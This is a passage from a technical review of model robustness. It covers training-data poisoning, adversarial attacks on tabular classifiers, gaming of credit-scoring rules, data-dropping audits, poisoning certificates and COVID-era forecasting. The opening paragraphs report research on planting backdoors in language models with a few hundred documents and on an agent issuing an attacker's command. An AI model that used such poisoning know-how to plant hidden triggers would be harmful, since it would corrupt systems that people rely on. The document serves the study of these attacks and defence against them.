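Choosing a smaller model would have helped against some of these attacks, but it would rarely have been enough. By Bowen and colleagues' reading of the results, Wan and colleagues' smallest model still misclassified about 40% of the targeted texts. Hu and colleagues' smallest agent still issued the attacker's command on 13.1% of prompts in the more vulnerable setting. For Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with only 600 million parameters.

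Wan and colleagues also tried three ways to limit what their 3-billion-parameter model learned without making it smaller.

| Defence | Targeted texts misclassified | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten passes through the data) | 92.8% | – |
| Stopping after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Learning in steps a tenth as large | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Removing the 6.3% of examples with the largest errors and retraining | 35.2% | 3.0% |

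All three left the model less vulnerable than the 770-million-parameter model was after full training. Stopping early works because the model learns the ordinary patterns sooner than the planted ones. But the modeller has to give up accuracy without knowing whether the data is poisoned, and the model might also need more than two passes to learn a rare but genuine pattern.

Removing the examples with the largest errors is a form of trimming and is vulnerable to masking. When Wan and colleagues measured the errors after two passes, they removed half of the planted examples by discarding 6.3% of the data. After six passes, the model had fitted the planted examples so well that removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

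How much performance is lost by using a smaller model also depends on the task. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, larger models solved a steadily higher share of programming tasks. Choosing the smallest model would have reduced the average success rate of the attacks from 94.23% to 78.63%, but the code would have been worse. The defence tested in that paper reduced the success rate to below 10% at every model size without making the code worse.

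A small model could have a more useful advantage if it needs less text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 600-million-parameter model uses 12 billion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter one uses 260 billion. The smaller dataset takes less work to check and can come from fewer sources, which gives an attacker fewer places to plant documents. This benefit comes from the amount of data, not the number of parameters, so it disappears if developers train a small model on as much text as a large one. Hu and colleagues did this when they gave their 0.6-billion-parameter model the same 100 billion tokens as the others.

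## Experiments: extreme and manipulated inputs at prediction time

An extreme or false input at prediction time doesn't change the fitted coefficients, so leverage and breakdown points no longer matter. The damage depends on how steeply the prediction changes with each predictor and on which predictors the error or the attacker can affect.

### Small coefficients or evenly spread ones

A linear model with weights w₁ to wₚ multiplies each predictor by its weight and adds up the results. If predictor j shifts by δⱼ, the prediction therefore changes by Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ. Suppose every predictor may shift by up to e in either direction. No term can exceed e|wⱼ|, and an attacker can reach all of these maxima at once by raising the predictors with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. The largest possible change is

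e × Σⱼ|wⱼ|.

If the attacker may change only one predictor, the best choice is the one with the largest weight, and the limit becomes

e × maxⱼ|wⱼ|.

The next comparison is between a sparse model with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and a spread model with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). All four predictors are on the same scale.

| What may change | Largest change, sparse model | Largest change, spread model |
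|---|---|---|
| Every predictor, by up to e each | e | e |
| Any two predictors, by up to e each | e | 0.5e |
| Any one predictor, by up to e | e | 0.25e |
| Every predictor, with squared shifts adding up to at most e² | e | 0.5e |
| Only the fourth predictor, by up to e | 0 | 0.25e |

When every predictor can shift, small weights help, but it makes no difference whether the same total weight is on one predictor or spread over four. When the attacker can change only a few predictors but can choose which, spreading the weight helps. The sparse model does better only if the attacker cannot change the one predictor it uses. If an accident changes one of the four predictors at random, the average change in the prediction is 0.25e for both models, but the sparse model's prediction changes by the full e in a quarter of cases and not at all in the rest.

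The Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which determines how far an attacker can move the prediction when every predictor can shift by up to a fixed amount. Ridge penalises the sum of squared weights, and the square root of that sum determines how far the prediction can move when the squared shifts have a fixed total. Neither directly penalises the largest weight, which matters when an attacker can falsify only one entry. But ridge is safer against that attack because it splits the weight between near-identical predictors, while the Lasso may not.

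Spreading the weight sacrifices little accuracy only if several predictors carry the same information. Suppose the first predictor equals the response exactly and the other three are unrelated to it, all with a standard deviation of 1. The sparse model is then always right. Even without tampering, the spread model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, hardly better than the 1 from predicting the average every time.

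Shrinking all of a classifier's weights and its intercept by the same factor doesn't help, because the scores shrink by that factor too and the same shift in the input still reverses the prediction.

All of these limits grow with e, so an extreme enough input can move either model's prediction by any amount. If a clerk enters 12,000 square feet for a house of 1,200, the five-house line's valuation rises from $240,000 to $2.4 million. Capping the floor area at 3,000, the largest value in the training data, reduces that valuation to $600,000, but it would also undervalue a mansion that really is larger. A decision tree has such a cap built in, because its prediction stops changing beyond its last split. For the same reason, it cannot follow a real trend past the range of its training data, as in the pandemic.

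### Everyday noise in the inputs

Most input errors are small and unintentional. In *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) describe a test they developed at the bank Wells Fargo to measure how much such errors change a model's predictions. They add random noise to each case many times, take the root mean square of the changes in its prediction, and average this over all cases. The size of the noise in each predictor is a fixed fraction b of that predictor's standard deviation. In the standard version, the noise also has the same correlations as the data, so that a perturbed case remains plausible.

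For a linear model, the result can be derived without an experiment. The noise has the same correlations as the data and b times its standard deviations, so it typically moves a prediction by b times the standard deviation of the model's predictions, however the model distributes its weight. If a house-price model's predictions have a standard deviation of $80,000, noise of 2% moves them by about $1,600, whether the model uses one column or eighty.

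If the four predictors in the example are near copies of each other, correlated noise shifts the predictions of the sparse and spread models equally. Independent noise shifts the spread model's predictions only half as much as the sparse model's, because the errors partly cancel. Prakash R and colleagues found that at low noise levels both kinds disturb the correlations in a dataset only slightly and about equally. The choice between them can still decide which of two linear models looks more robust. Independent noise is more realistic when the inputs come from separate sources with separate errors.

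Prakash R and colleagues also warn that a very stable model may simply be flat.

### Attacks on models of tabular data

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on three classification tasks. One used 28 predictors to separate accepted from rejected credit requests, another used 63 to recognise phishing addresses, and the third used 186 to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change many predictors at once, as long as the total change stays within a limit. The altered case must also satisfy rules about the data, such as that a salary can't be negative.

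The attack has two stages. The first repeatedly moves the predictors in the direction that most increases the model's error, repairing any broken rules after each step. The second is a slower search that keeps a population of altered cases and selects those that come closest to causing a wrong prediction with small, valid changes. It also works on trees, whose predictions have no slope to follow.

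The table shows the percentage of cases in the class of interest that each model classified correctly before and after the full attack. TabICL is the predecessor of TabICLv2. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees fitted to random samples of the data.

| Model | Credit, before | Credit, after | Phishing, before | Phishing, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
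| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 56.9 | 77.6 | 63.6 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 | 77.5 | 60.9 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 93.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 93.6 | 8.3 | 75.5 | 46.0 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 92.5 | 47.1 | 72.3 | 50.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 95.9 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 97.4 | 16.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| TabPFN | 59.7 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 25.2 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
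| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 20.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |

STG, a neural network that has a gate on each predictor and learns during training which gates to close, did best on all three tasks. The results for other networks in the table make it doubtful that parsimony explains its resistance. RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, which also tends to produce a sparse network, yet it failed on practically every case in the credit data. TabNet selects a few predictors at each step of its calculation, and Djilani and colleagues rank it as the least robust model overall. They call STG the most robust of the conventional models but don't attribute this to feature selection, and the networks differ in many other ways.

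STG doesn't seem to lead on the credit data only because it is hard to search. Djilani and colleagues also altered cases to fool one model and tried them on the others. Cases designed against VIME cut RLN's score to 7.6% and TabPFN's to 9.9%, but STG still recognised 62.1% of them. For TabPFN, these cases were nearly as damaging as a direct attack, so keeping a model secret may give little protection if an attacker can train another on similar data.

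The rankings also depend on the task. RLN came last on the credit data and second on the intensive-care data. The random forest kept 43% of its original score on credit and 50% on phishing, while XGBoost kept 15% and 17%. On intensive care, the forest kept 22% and XGBoost kept 44%.

The scores after the attack are best read as upper limits, because a longer attack can lower them. When Djilani and colleagues ran the attack's second stage for 200 rounds instead of 50, the scores of TabPFN and TabICL on phishing fell by more than half. The table is based on 100 rounds. The measure also counts only one class, so a model that assigned every case to that class would score 100% under any attack. This limitation can't explain the gap between STG and RLN on credit, because the two had similar scores before the attack and similar overall accuracy.

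None of the nine models is linear, so the comparison doesn't include the simplest alternative. Other evidence on how simple models handle input changes conflicts. Ridge lost less accuracy than TabPFN in tests by Biloš and colleagues, but only large networks classified altered digits accurately in the experiments that Bubeck and Sellke discuss alongside their law of robustness. However, the ridge result is about how far accuracy fell, while the digit result is about how much accuracy remained.

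### Changing the training instead of the model

Djilani and colleagues then retrained the conventional networks on altered cases with correct labels (adversarial training). On the credit data, RLN's score under attack rose from 0.0% to 63.0% and TabTransformer's from 5.6% to 69.9%. Both also recognised slightly more unaltered cases than before. On this task, adversarial training made a larger difference than any choice among the nine models.

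It did not work for every model. VIME reached only 10.2% on the same data, and TabNet no longer recognised any cases. The paper contradicts itself on STG, giving a score of 81.5% in the introduction and 13.4% in the results.

Djilani and colleagues defended TabPFN and TabICL by replacing rows of the training table with altered versions that kept their correct labels, leaving the models' parameters unchanged. This raised TabPFN's score under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% on credit and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing, with little effect on its accuracy for unaltered cases. Adjusting TabPFN's parameters instead raised the scores to only 12.0% and 31.2%, so the more effective defence did not change the number of parameters.

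### People who change what the model measures

An attacker in these tests can alter any predictor within the rules, but people who want a loan or a benefit have to change their actual behaviour, which takes effort. Lenders in several developing countries set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

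Björkegren and colleagues model the effort as a cost that grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and moving d units away from one's natural behaviour costs cd²/2, the best choice is

d = β/c.

The person's score then rises by β × β/c = β²/c. Doubling a weight therefore quadruples the distortion, because people change their behaviour twice as much and each unit of change adds twice as much to the score.

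This gives a third answer for the two models with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If every behaviour has a cost of 1, the score rises by 1 under the sparse model and by 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 under the spread one, even though people may change all four behaviours. If the first behaviour is hard to fake, with a cost of 10, and the others are easy, with a cost of 0.1, the score rises by 0.1 under the sparse model and by 1.88 under the spread one. A sparse model is therefore safer if its few predictors are hard to change.

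The Lasso does not account for how easily an input can be faked. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the behaviour that best predicted the outcome was also the easier of two to fake. As the penalty increased, the Lasso dropped the harder-to-fake behaviour first.

If everyone inflated their score by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it. The harm comes from differences between people, because a high score may then reflect either the quality the rule is looking for or a talent for gaming it. To allow for this, Björkegren and colleagues choose the intercept α and the weights β to minimise the average of

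[y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]²,

where y is the correct decision, x is a person's natural behaviour and C contains that person's costs. Ordinary least squares is the same formula without C⁻¹β, the expected change in behaviour. They call the result a strategy-robust rule.

Repeated retraining is a more common response, but it can perform badly. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show large effects, retraining on the latest behaviour alternated between rules that people could exploit in different ways. In a similar simulation in an earlier version of the work, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), retraining on all past behaviour took more than a thousand rounds to reach stable rules.

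### The experiment in Kenya

To test the method on people, Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app offered no rewards in some weeks, and in others it offered randomly chosen rewards for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. By these estimates, a reward of one cent per text or call would add about 29 outgoing texts a week but only about two outgoing calls.

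In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some faced a Lasso rule and others a strategy-robust rule, each using at most three behaviours. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the full rule and an earnings calculator.

For income, the Lasso rule added 0.625 cents per outgoing call and 0.065 per incoming text, and subtracted 0.395 per outgoing text. The strategy-robust rule added 0.542 cents per outgoing call and subtracted 0.107 per outgoing text and 0.121 per evening text. With these weights (β) and the estimated costs (c), the formula β²/c implies that a typical person could gain about 5.4 cents under the Lasso rule, 4.5 of them from outgoing texts, and about 1.2 cents under the strategy-robust rule.

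The next table covers every characteristic the app predicted, including income, intelligence and marital status. It shows the typical difference (root mean square) between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them.

| Condition | Lasso | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without rewards | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

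The strategy-robust rule did slightly worse than the Lasso rule on unmanipulated behaviour, but its error was 11% lower when people knew the rule (p = 0.021). Revealing the Lasso rule raised its error by 23%, while switching from the unrevealed Lasso rule to a revealed strategy-robust rule raised the error by only 9.3%. When participants didn't see the rule, the difference between the two was small and uncertain, and most changes in behaviour went in the direction that lowered the payment, evidently because people guessed the rule badly.

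The difference between the two rules came from a fitting criterion that took people's likely reactions into account. Parsimony can't explain it, because both rules were linear, used a Lasso penalty and had the same maximum number of predictors.

The result for income alone is much weaker. When the rules were revealed, the strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the Lasso had an error of $3.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, which implies that paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of roughly $3.60. The revealed Lasso did no better than this flat payment, which is the simplest possible rule and can't be gamed.

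The model of behaviour also overestimated the error of the revealed Lasso rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It came close for the strategy-robust rules, predicting $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the method works by avoiding weights that invite manipulation, not by predicting exactly how much manipulation there will be. Rough estimates of the costs of manipulation may therefore be enough. When they replaced the measured costs with guesses from a survey, the simulated error of the revealed income rule was $3.64, compared with $3.59 with the measured costs and $3.88 for the Lasso. For intelligence, the survey-based rule did no better than the Lasso.

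A simpler defence is to delete the predictors that are easiest to fake. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this by letting the Lasso choose only from the half or the quarter of behaviours that were hardest to change. The resulting rules were harder to game, but in some cases they predicted less well because useful behaviours were missing. In extreme cases, no remaining behaviour was predictive enough for the Lasso to keep. The strategy-robust income rule kept outgoing texts, the easiest behaviour to fake, but gave them about a quarter of the weight the Lasso did.

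## Audits: how few data points overturn a result

An audit looks for the smallest set of data points whose removal or change would reverse the conclusion of a finished analysis. Unlike a poisoning experiment, which adds bad points to clean data, an audit doesn't require knowing whether any of the points are wrong. If a conclusion depends on three households out of ten thousand, a clerk's mistakes, a few refusals to answer the survey or three false records could have produced it.

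### How the audit works

Checking every possible set of points takes too long. There are about a billion ways to drop 4 points out of 400, so at one second per analysis the check would take over 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) instead approximates the effect of dropping points with Hampel's influence function.

The auditor gives every data point a weight of 1 and represents removing a point by lowering its weight to 0. A point's influence score is the rate at which the result changes with that weight, which equals the influence function at that point divided by the number of points. Removing the point changes the result by roughly minus its score, and removing several points changes it by roughly minus the sum of their scores. To push the result down, the auditor adds up the scores, starting with the largest, until the predicted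 change is big enough to reverse the conclusion. The number of scores added is the estimated number of points that must be removed to reverse it.

The auditor then refits the model without those points. If the conclusion reverses, removing them is enough to overturn it, regardless of any error in the approximation. A smaller set may also be enough.

Broderick and colleagues applied this to a trial of small business loans (microcredit) among about 16,500 Mexican households. The regression's only predictor is whether a household was in the group with greater access to loans. The estimated effect on profit was −$4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Based on one household's score, they predicted that dropping it would raise the estimate by $4.95, to $0.40, and the refit gave $0.40. Dropping 15 households changed the estimate to $7.03 with a standard error of $2.55, which most researchers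 would report as a significant benefit.

### Findings that under 1% of the data reversed

The original estimate in Mexico was not significant, so its sign was uncertain. Broderick and colleagues also audited findings with much stronger statistical support. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and researchers later surveyed participants about their health. In Mexico, the Progresa programme gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages, and researchers measured the consumption of those households and their better-off neighbours.

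| Effect | Estimate (standard error) | Points dropped to reverse the sign | Points dropped for a significant result of the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid on not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 219 (0.94%) |
| Medicaid on days of good mental health | 2.08 (0.64) | 123 (0.57%) | 212 (0.98%) |
| Cash transfers on poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 986 (9.37%) |
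| Cash transfers on other households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | Not reached with 92 (2.16%) |
| Microcredit on profit, Mexico | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Microcredit on profit, Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |

The first Medicaid estimate was more than five times its standard error, yet dropping 0.66% of respondents reversed it. For another health outcome in the same study, dropping 10 people made the effect non-significant. The effect of cash transfers on the poor households themselves was much harder to overturn.

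Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, extended the audit to biology. They compared the activity of thousands of genes in intestinal cells from healthy people and people with ulcerative colitis. Dropping under 1% of the cells flipped the results for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell flipped hundreds. These counts overstate the problem, because with so many genes, some results will always lie close to the threshold for significance. But dropping 1 to 2% of the cells also changed the summary that biologists would interpret, replacing at least half of the ten groups of genes most associated with the disease.

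### Why a simple regression can be fragile

Broderick and colleagues show that the predicted outcome depends on three quantities. The signal Δ is how far the estimate must move to reverse the conclusion. The noise σ is the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of data points. The shape T depends on the share of the data dropped and on how the influence scores are distributed. The audit predicts a reversal if

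Δ/σ ≤ T.

When 1% of the data may go, T is 0.0266 for normally distributed scores and cannot exceed 0.0995 for any distribution.

Suppose a trial has 40,000 participants, half of whom receive a treatment. The outcome is normally distributed in both groups, with a standard deviation of 100, and the treated group's average is 5 higher. The standard error is 1, so the estimate is five standard errors from zero. If the treatment had no effect, an estimate that far from zero would occur less than once in a million trials. Dropping the 200 highest outcomes among the treated and the 200 lowest among the untreated, 1% of each group, changes the difference from 5 to about −0.4. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so removing it lowers the treated average by about 2.7, and removing the bottom 1% raises the untreated average by the same amount.

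This regression has only two parameters, its assumptions hold exactly, and none of its data points is a gross outlier. A larger trial would not make the estimate less sensitive to dropped data. With 4 million participants, the standard error would be 0.1, but dropping 1% of them would still move the estimate by 5.4. By the same arithmetic, with normally distributed scores and more than about 5,400 data points, an auditor can turn almost any non-significant result into a significant one by dropping 1% of the data.

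Some of the real cases did involve outliers. Removing one influential Mexican household reduced the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so that household accounted for about 70% of the squared standard error. The Medicaid results are better evidence that a few data points can overturn a result without being outliers, because the outcomes are yes-or-no answers or numbers of days out of 30, which leave little room for an extreme response.

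Parsimony does not fix a low signal-to-noise ratio and can lower it further, because dropping a predictor that explains part of the response makes the residuals larger and so increases the noise. In the cash-transfer study, the effects on the better-off households were significant at the 5% level when the regression included background characteristics but only at the 10% level without them.

A more elaborate model does not solve the problem either. Broderick and colleagues also audited a Bayesian model that combined seven microcredit trials and allowed for extreme profits. Dropping 0.21% of the data reversed the sign of the estimated average effect of microcredit on positive profits.

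### How many removals least squares withstands

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, ask how sensitive least squares should be when nothing is wrong with the data. They assume n independent data points from one distribution without heavy tails, and p predictors that are not too strongly correlated. If an adversary removes the worst possible k points, the coefficients together move by at most a constant times

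(k/n) log(en/k) + (1/n)√(kp log(en/k)),

with high probability, where e is about 2.718. With 10,000 points and 10 removals, this expression is 0.010 for 5 predictors and 0.028 for 500. Having fewer predictors therefore does tighten the guarantee, though a hundredfold reduction only cuts it by about two thirds. For a single coefficient chosen in advance, the term with p disappears.

The bound shrinks to zero as the removed share k/n does, so on well-behaved data least squares withstands the loss of any small enough share of the points. Azar and colleagues also prove that it does not withstand the loss of a fixed share, such as 1%, however large the dataset. The audits are consistent with this. In the trial with 40,000 participants, dropping the worst 400 reverses the result, but dropping the worst 40 moves the estimate by only about 0.7. The theorem limits only how far a coefficient moves,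 and a small change can reverse the sign of a small coefficient.

A stricter requirement is that the estimate stay about as accurate as it was on the full data, which requires k to be well below √(np)/log n. With 10,000 points, that expression is about 22 for 4 predictors and 109 for 100 predictors, but these are only orders of magnitude because the theory leaves out the constants. The limit rises with more predictors only because they make the full-data estimate less accurate.

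Azar and colleagues recommend checking for heavy tails, dependent observations or near-duplicate predictors when a few data points overturn a result. They found heavy tails in the cash-transfer data, even though the original researchers had removed households with consumption above 10,000. Broderick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that trimming outliers doesn't guarantee robustness. But in the last two periods the cutoff was more than 35 standard deviations above the better-off households' average, which left many extreme values in the data.

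Azar and colleagues refitted the same linear model with Huber's loss and counted how many removals it took to reverse the sign.

| Households and period | Least squares | Huber's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, first | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, second | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, third | 555 | 1,145 |
| Better-off, first | 5 | 5 |
| Better-off, second | 21 | 124 |
| Better-off, third | 26 | 162 |

The exception was an estimate that was not significant initially, for which removing five data points was enough under either loss. Both columns had the same number of predictors, so the improvement came entirely from the fitting criterion. Azar and colleagues found no such advantage for Huber's loss on data without heavy tails.

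A 2022 study by Martinez compared official economic growth with satellite images of lights at night and concluded that autocracies overstate their growth. It used 3,895 observations, each for one country in one year, but dropping 110 of them reverses the key coefficient. These 110 come disproportionately from a few countries and from the earliest and latest years. The result is this fragile because observations from the same country resemble each other, so the dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. With Huber's loss, reversing the coefficient took 170 removals.

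### When the approximation misses the culprits

Adding up influence scores ignores how removing one point changes the influence of the others. This can cause a large error, as in the earlier masking example, with responses of 1, 2, 3, 24 and 25 at x = 1 to 5. The least-squares slope is 7, and the corrupted point at x = 5 has an influence score of zero because it lies exactly on the line. An auditor using the scores to find the two points whose removal lowers the slope most would choose those at x = 4 and x = 2, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The predicted slope after removing them is 6.2, and the refit gives 6. Removing the two corrupted points, at x = 4 and x = 5, gives a slope of 1.

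A greedy search avoids the mistake here. It drops the point whose removal lowers the slope most, refits, and repeats. Removing the point at x = 4 lowers the slope to 6.14. In the new fit, the point at x = 5, which had looked harmless, also raises the slope, and removing it brings the slope to 1. Kuschnig, Zens and Cuaresma proposed this method in 2021, and Azar and colleagues used it for their counts. It requires far more fits than the influence method and can also miss the smallest set, for example when two points change the result only if both are removed.

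The approximation can even predict the wrong direction. In the Bayesian microcredit model, Broderick and colleagues dropped 0.5% of the data to try to lower a parameter for how much the effect on losses varies between countries. On a logarithmic scale, the audit predicted a fall from −2.3 to −4.1, but the parameter rose to −0.2 when they refit the model. They attribute such errors to parameters near the edge of their permitted range, such as a variance close to zero, since variances cannot be negative. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for similar failures in ordinary datasets that nobody has tampered with, when the auditor drops only a small share of the data.

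Refitting the model without certain points can confirm that a result is fragile. An audit that finds no such points does not prove the result is safe, because a proof would have to cover every set of points the auditor might have dropped.

### Proving that a prediction would not change

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to the training data would alter a particular prediction. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that produces certificates for decision trees. Its example has 13 training points, each white or black, and a tree that tests only whether x is at most 10. Nine points have x at most 10, seven of them white, and the other four points are all black. The tree therefore classifies a new case with x = 5 as white.

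Suppose a tamperer may have planted up to two of the 13 points. The clean data could then be any of 92 sets, including all 13 points. Antidote computes the range of each count instead of building 92 trees. Splitting at 10 remains a best choice whichever two points are removed. The white share on the low side ranges from 5/7, if both planted points were white, to 1, if both were black. White always has the majority, so the planted points cannot have changed the prediction.

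For deeper trees, Antidote follows only the branches that the new case could take and carries the ranges from one split to the next. Drews and colleagues used it to prove that a tree would still classify an image of a handwritten 7 correctly if up to 192 of the training images had been planted. The proof took 90 seconds, while checking every possible dataset would have required training about 10⁴³² trees. The ranges are sometimes wider than necessary, so Antidote can fail to certify a safe prediction, but it never certifies an unsafe one. In these examples the guarantee covers planted rows, not genuine rows that someone altered, and a certified prediction can still be wrong.

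*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers a tamperer who relabels training cases to change the prediction for one chosen case, such as their own loan application. It defines robustness as the smallest number of labels that must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the chosen case the class the tamperer wants. In one example, relabelling two training images let a handwritten 0 be classified as a 4.

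They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. They therefore calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they split the training data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. Any classifier that gives the chosen case the desired class must disagree with at least that many of the original labels. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the chosen case with the desired label, train a classifier, and count how many original labels it gets wrong.

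Only the lower limit is a certificate, and it was usually weak. It averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets tested. On census data with 80,136 training records, the lower limit averaged 87 labels and the upper limit averaged 2,542. The lower limit was zero for at least half of the test cases in that dataset, although it exceeded 500 for 5% of them.

The definition also assumes that the classifier fits every altered label. Real classifiers misclassify some of their training cases, so a tamperer may succeed with fewer changes than the number in the certificate. On one collection of sentences, an older method that uses knowledge of the fitting procedure proposed an average of 67 changes per target and succeeded 61% of the time. The upper limit from Gupta and colleagues averaged 1,758 on the same data.

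### Are simple models easier to check?

A simple model that is no more robust than a complex one might still be preferable if analysts can establish exactly how robust it is. Decision trees support this argument. Drews and colleagues chose them partly because small changes in the training data are known to produce quite different trees. A certificate is valuable for such an unstable method because it identifies the predictions that an analyst can rely on, and it is feasible because each prediction depends on a short sequence of counts.

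Having few predictors also makes it easier to prove a useful maximum for how far dropping data points can move a least-squares coefficient. Azar and colleagues tested ACRE, an algorithm by Rubinstein and Hopkins that calculates such a maximum for dropping k points. In simulated datasets of 1,000 points with one predictor, this maximum was at most 1.3 times their theoretical minimum when up to 5% of the points could be dropped. With 200 predictors, it became too loose to be useful at around 3% of points dropped.

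The evidence from linear classifiers is less favourable. In the results of Gupta and colleagues, two datasets with only 16 predictors had average lower limits below one label, while one with 768 predictors averaged 560. In theory, fewer predictors should give better certificates, because a linear classifier can fit almost any labels in a part of the data with fewer cases than predictors, so such a part usually adds nothing to the lower limit. Gupta and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness also means that a linear model isn't simple enough to guarantee an exact answer.

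Complex models can be audited too. The influence audit works for any model whose fit changes smoothly with the weights of the data points, including the Bayesian microcredit model, although its errors there were larger. An analyst can also obtain certificates by organising the training in a particular way. A method Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020 splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so each training row affects only one model. If 60 of 100 models vote for one class and 40 for another, a tamperer has to change at least 10 rows to overturn the result, whether the models are straight lines or large neural networks. However, each model learns from only about a hundredth of the data.

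## Observation: forecasts through COVID-19 and tampering with deployed filters

An audit removes data points from a finished analysis to see how the results change. In 2020, the pandemic instead added the same few extreme months to almost every economic dataset. Forecasters had to decide how to treat those months while still producing forecasts, and several published the results under each choice.

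### The shock and the standard model

US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change, and by another 10 points in April, to 14.7%. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, describe the April change as two orders of magnitude larger than normal. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, report record changes in other series. Payroll employment fell about 15% between March and April, nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. Real income rose about 12% in the same month, three times the previous record, partly because the government sent stimulus payments.

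These were genuine events, so analysts couldn't simply correct them as they would a dropped zero.

Many macroeconomic forecasts come from a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several series from the recent past of all of them. With only unemployment u, consumption c and one month of history, the model is

uₜ = a₁ + b₁₁uₜ₋₁ + b₁₂cₜ₋₁ + error,
cₜ = a₂ + b₂₁uₜ₋₁ + b₂₂cₜ₋₁ + error.

Real VARs are much larger. Carriero and colleagues use 16 monthly series and 12 months of history, so each equation has 16 × 12 + 1 = 193 coefficients. The model is simple in that it is linear, but it has many predictors, so forecasters usually add a prior, which works like a ridge penalty and pulls the coefficients towards simple default values.

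In a VAR with 12 monthly lags, an extreme month such as April 2020 is a response in one row of the data and a predictor in the next 12 rows, where it has very high leverage.

### Refitting with the 2020 months

Lenza and Primiceri fitted a VAR for US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices to data from December 1988 to May 2020. March, April and May 2020 made up less than 1% of the sample, but when they treated these months like any others, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment grew without limit over time. They considered these results too unreasonable to plot.

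The penalty did not prevent this. Lenza and Primiceri estimate from the data how strongly the prior pulls on the coefficients. Including the three months made that pull much weaker, because fitting them required large changes in the coefficients. Cross-validation can weaken a Lasso penalty in the same way when one bad row dominates the prediction errors.

Carriero and colleagues fitted their larger VAR to data up to April 2020 and forecast payroll employment for May. The standard version, which assumes that the typical size of shocks never changes, predicted annualized growth of −136%, equivalent to a drop of about 11% in one month. (The annualized figure can fall below −100% because growth is measured in logarithms.) For the following few months it predicted between −64% and −124%. Payroll employment in fact rose in May.

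They also give a formula that shows how one month can have so much influence. Take a single series with yₜ = πyₜ₋₁ + error, and suppose the forecaster starts with a guess for π that has a standard deviation of ω. After month t, the estimate is a weighted average of the guess and the value that fits the new month exactly. The weight on the new month is

κ = ω² / (ω² + σ²/yₜ₋₁²),

where σ is the standard deviation of that month's error. If ω is 0.2, σ is 1 and the previous value was 1, the new month gets 4% of the weight. If the previous value was 15, it gets 90%. But if the model allows for a σ of 20 in that month, the weight falls to 2%. The equation for y is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from what the model assumes about the size of the error.

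### Three ways to treat the extreme months

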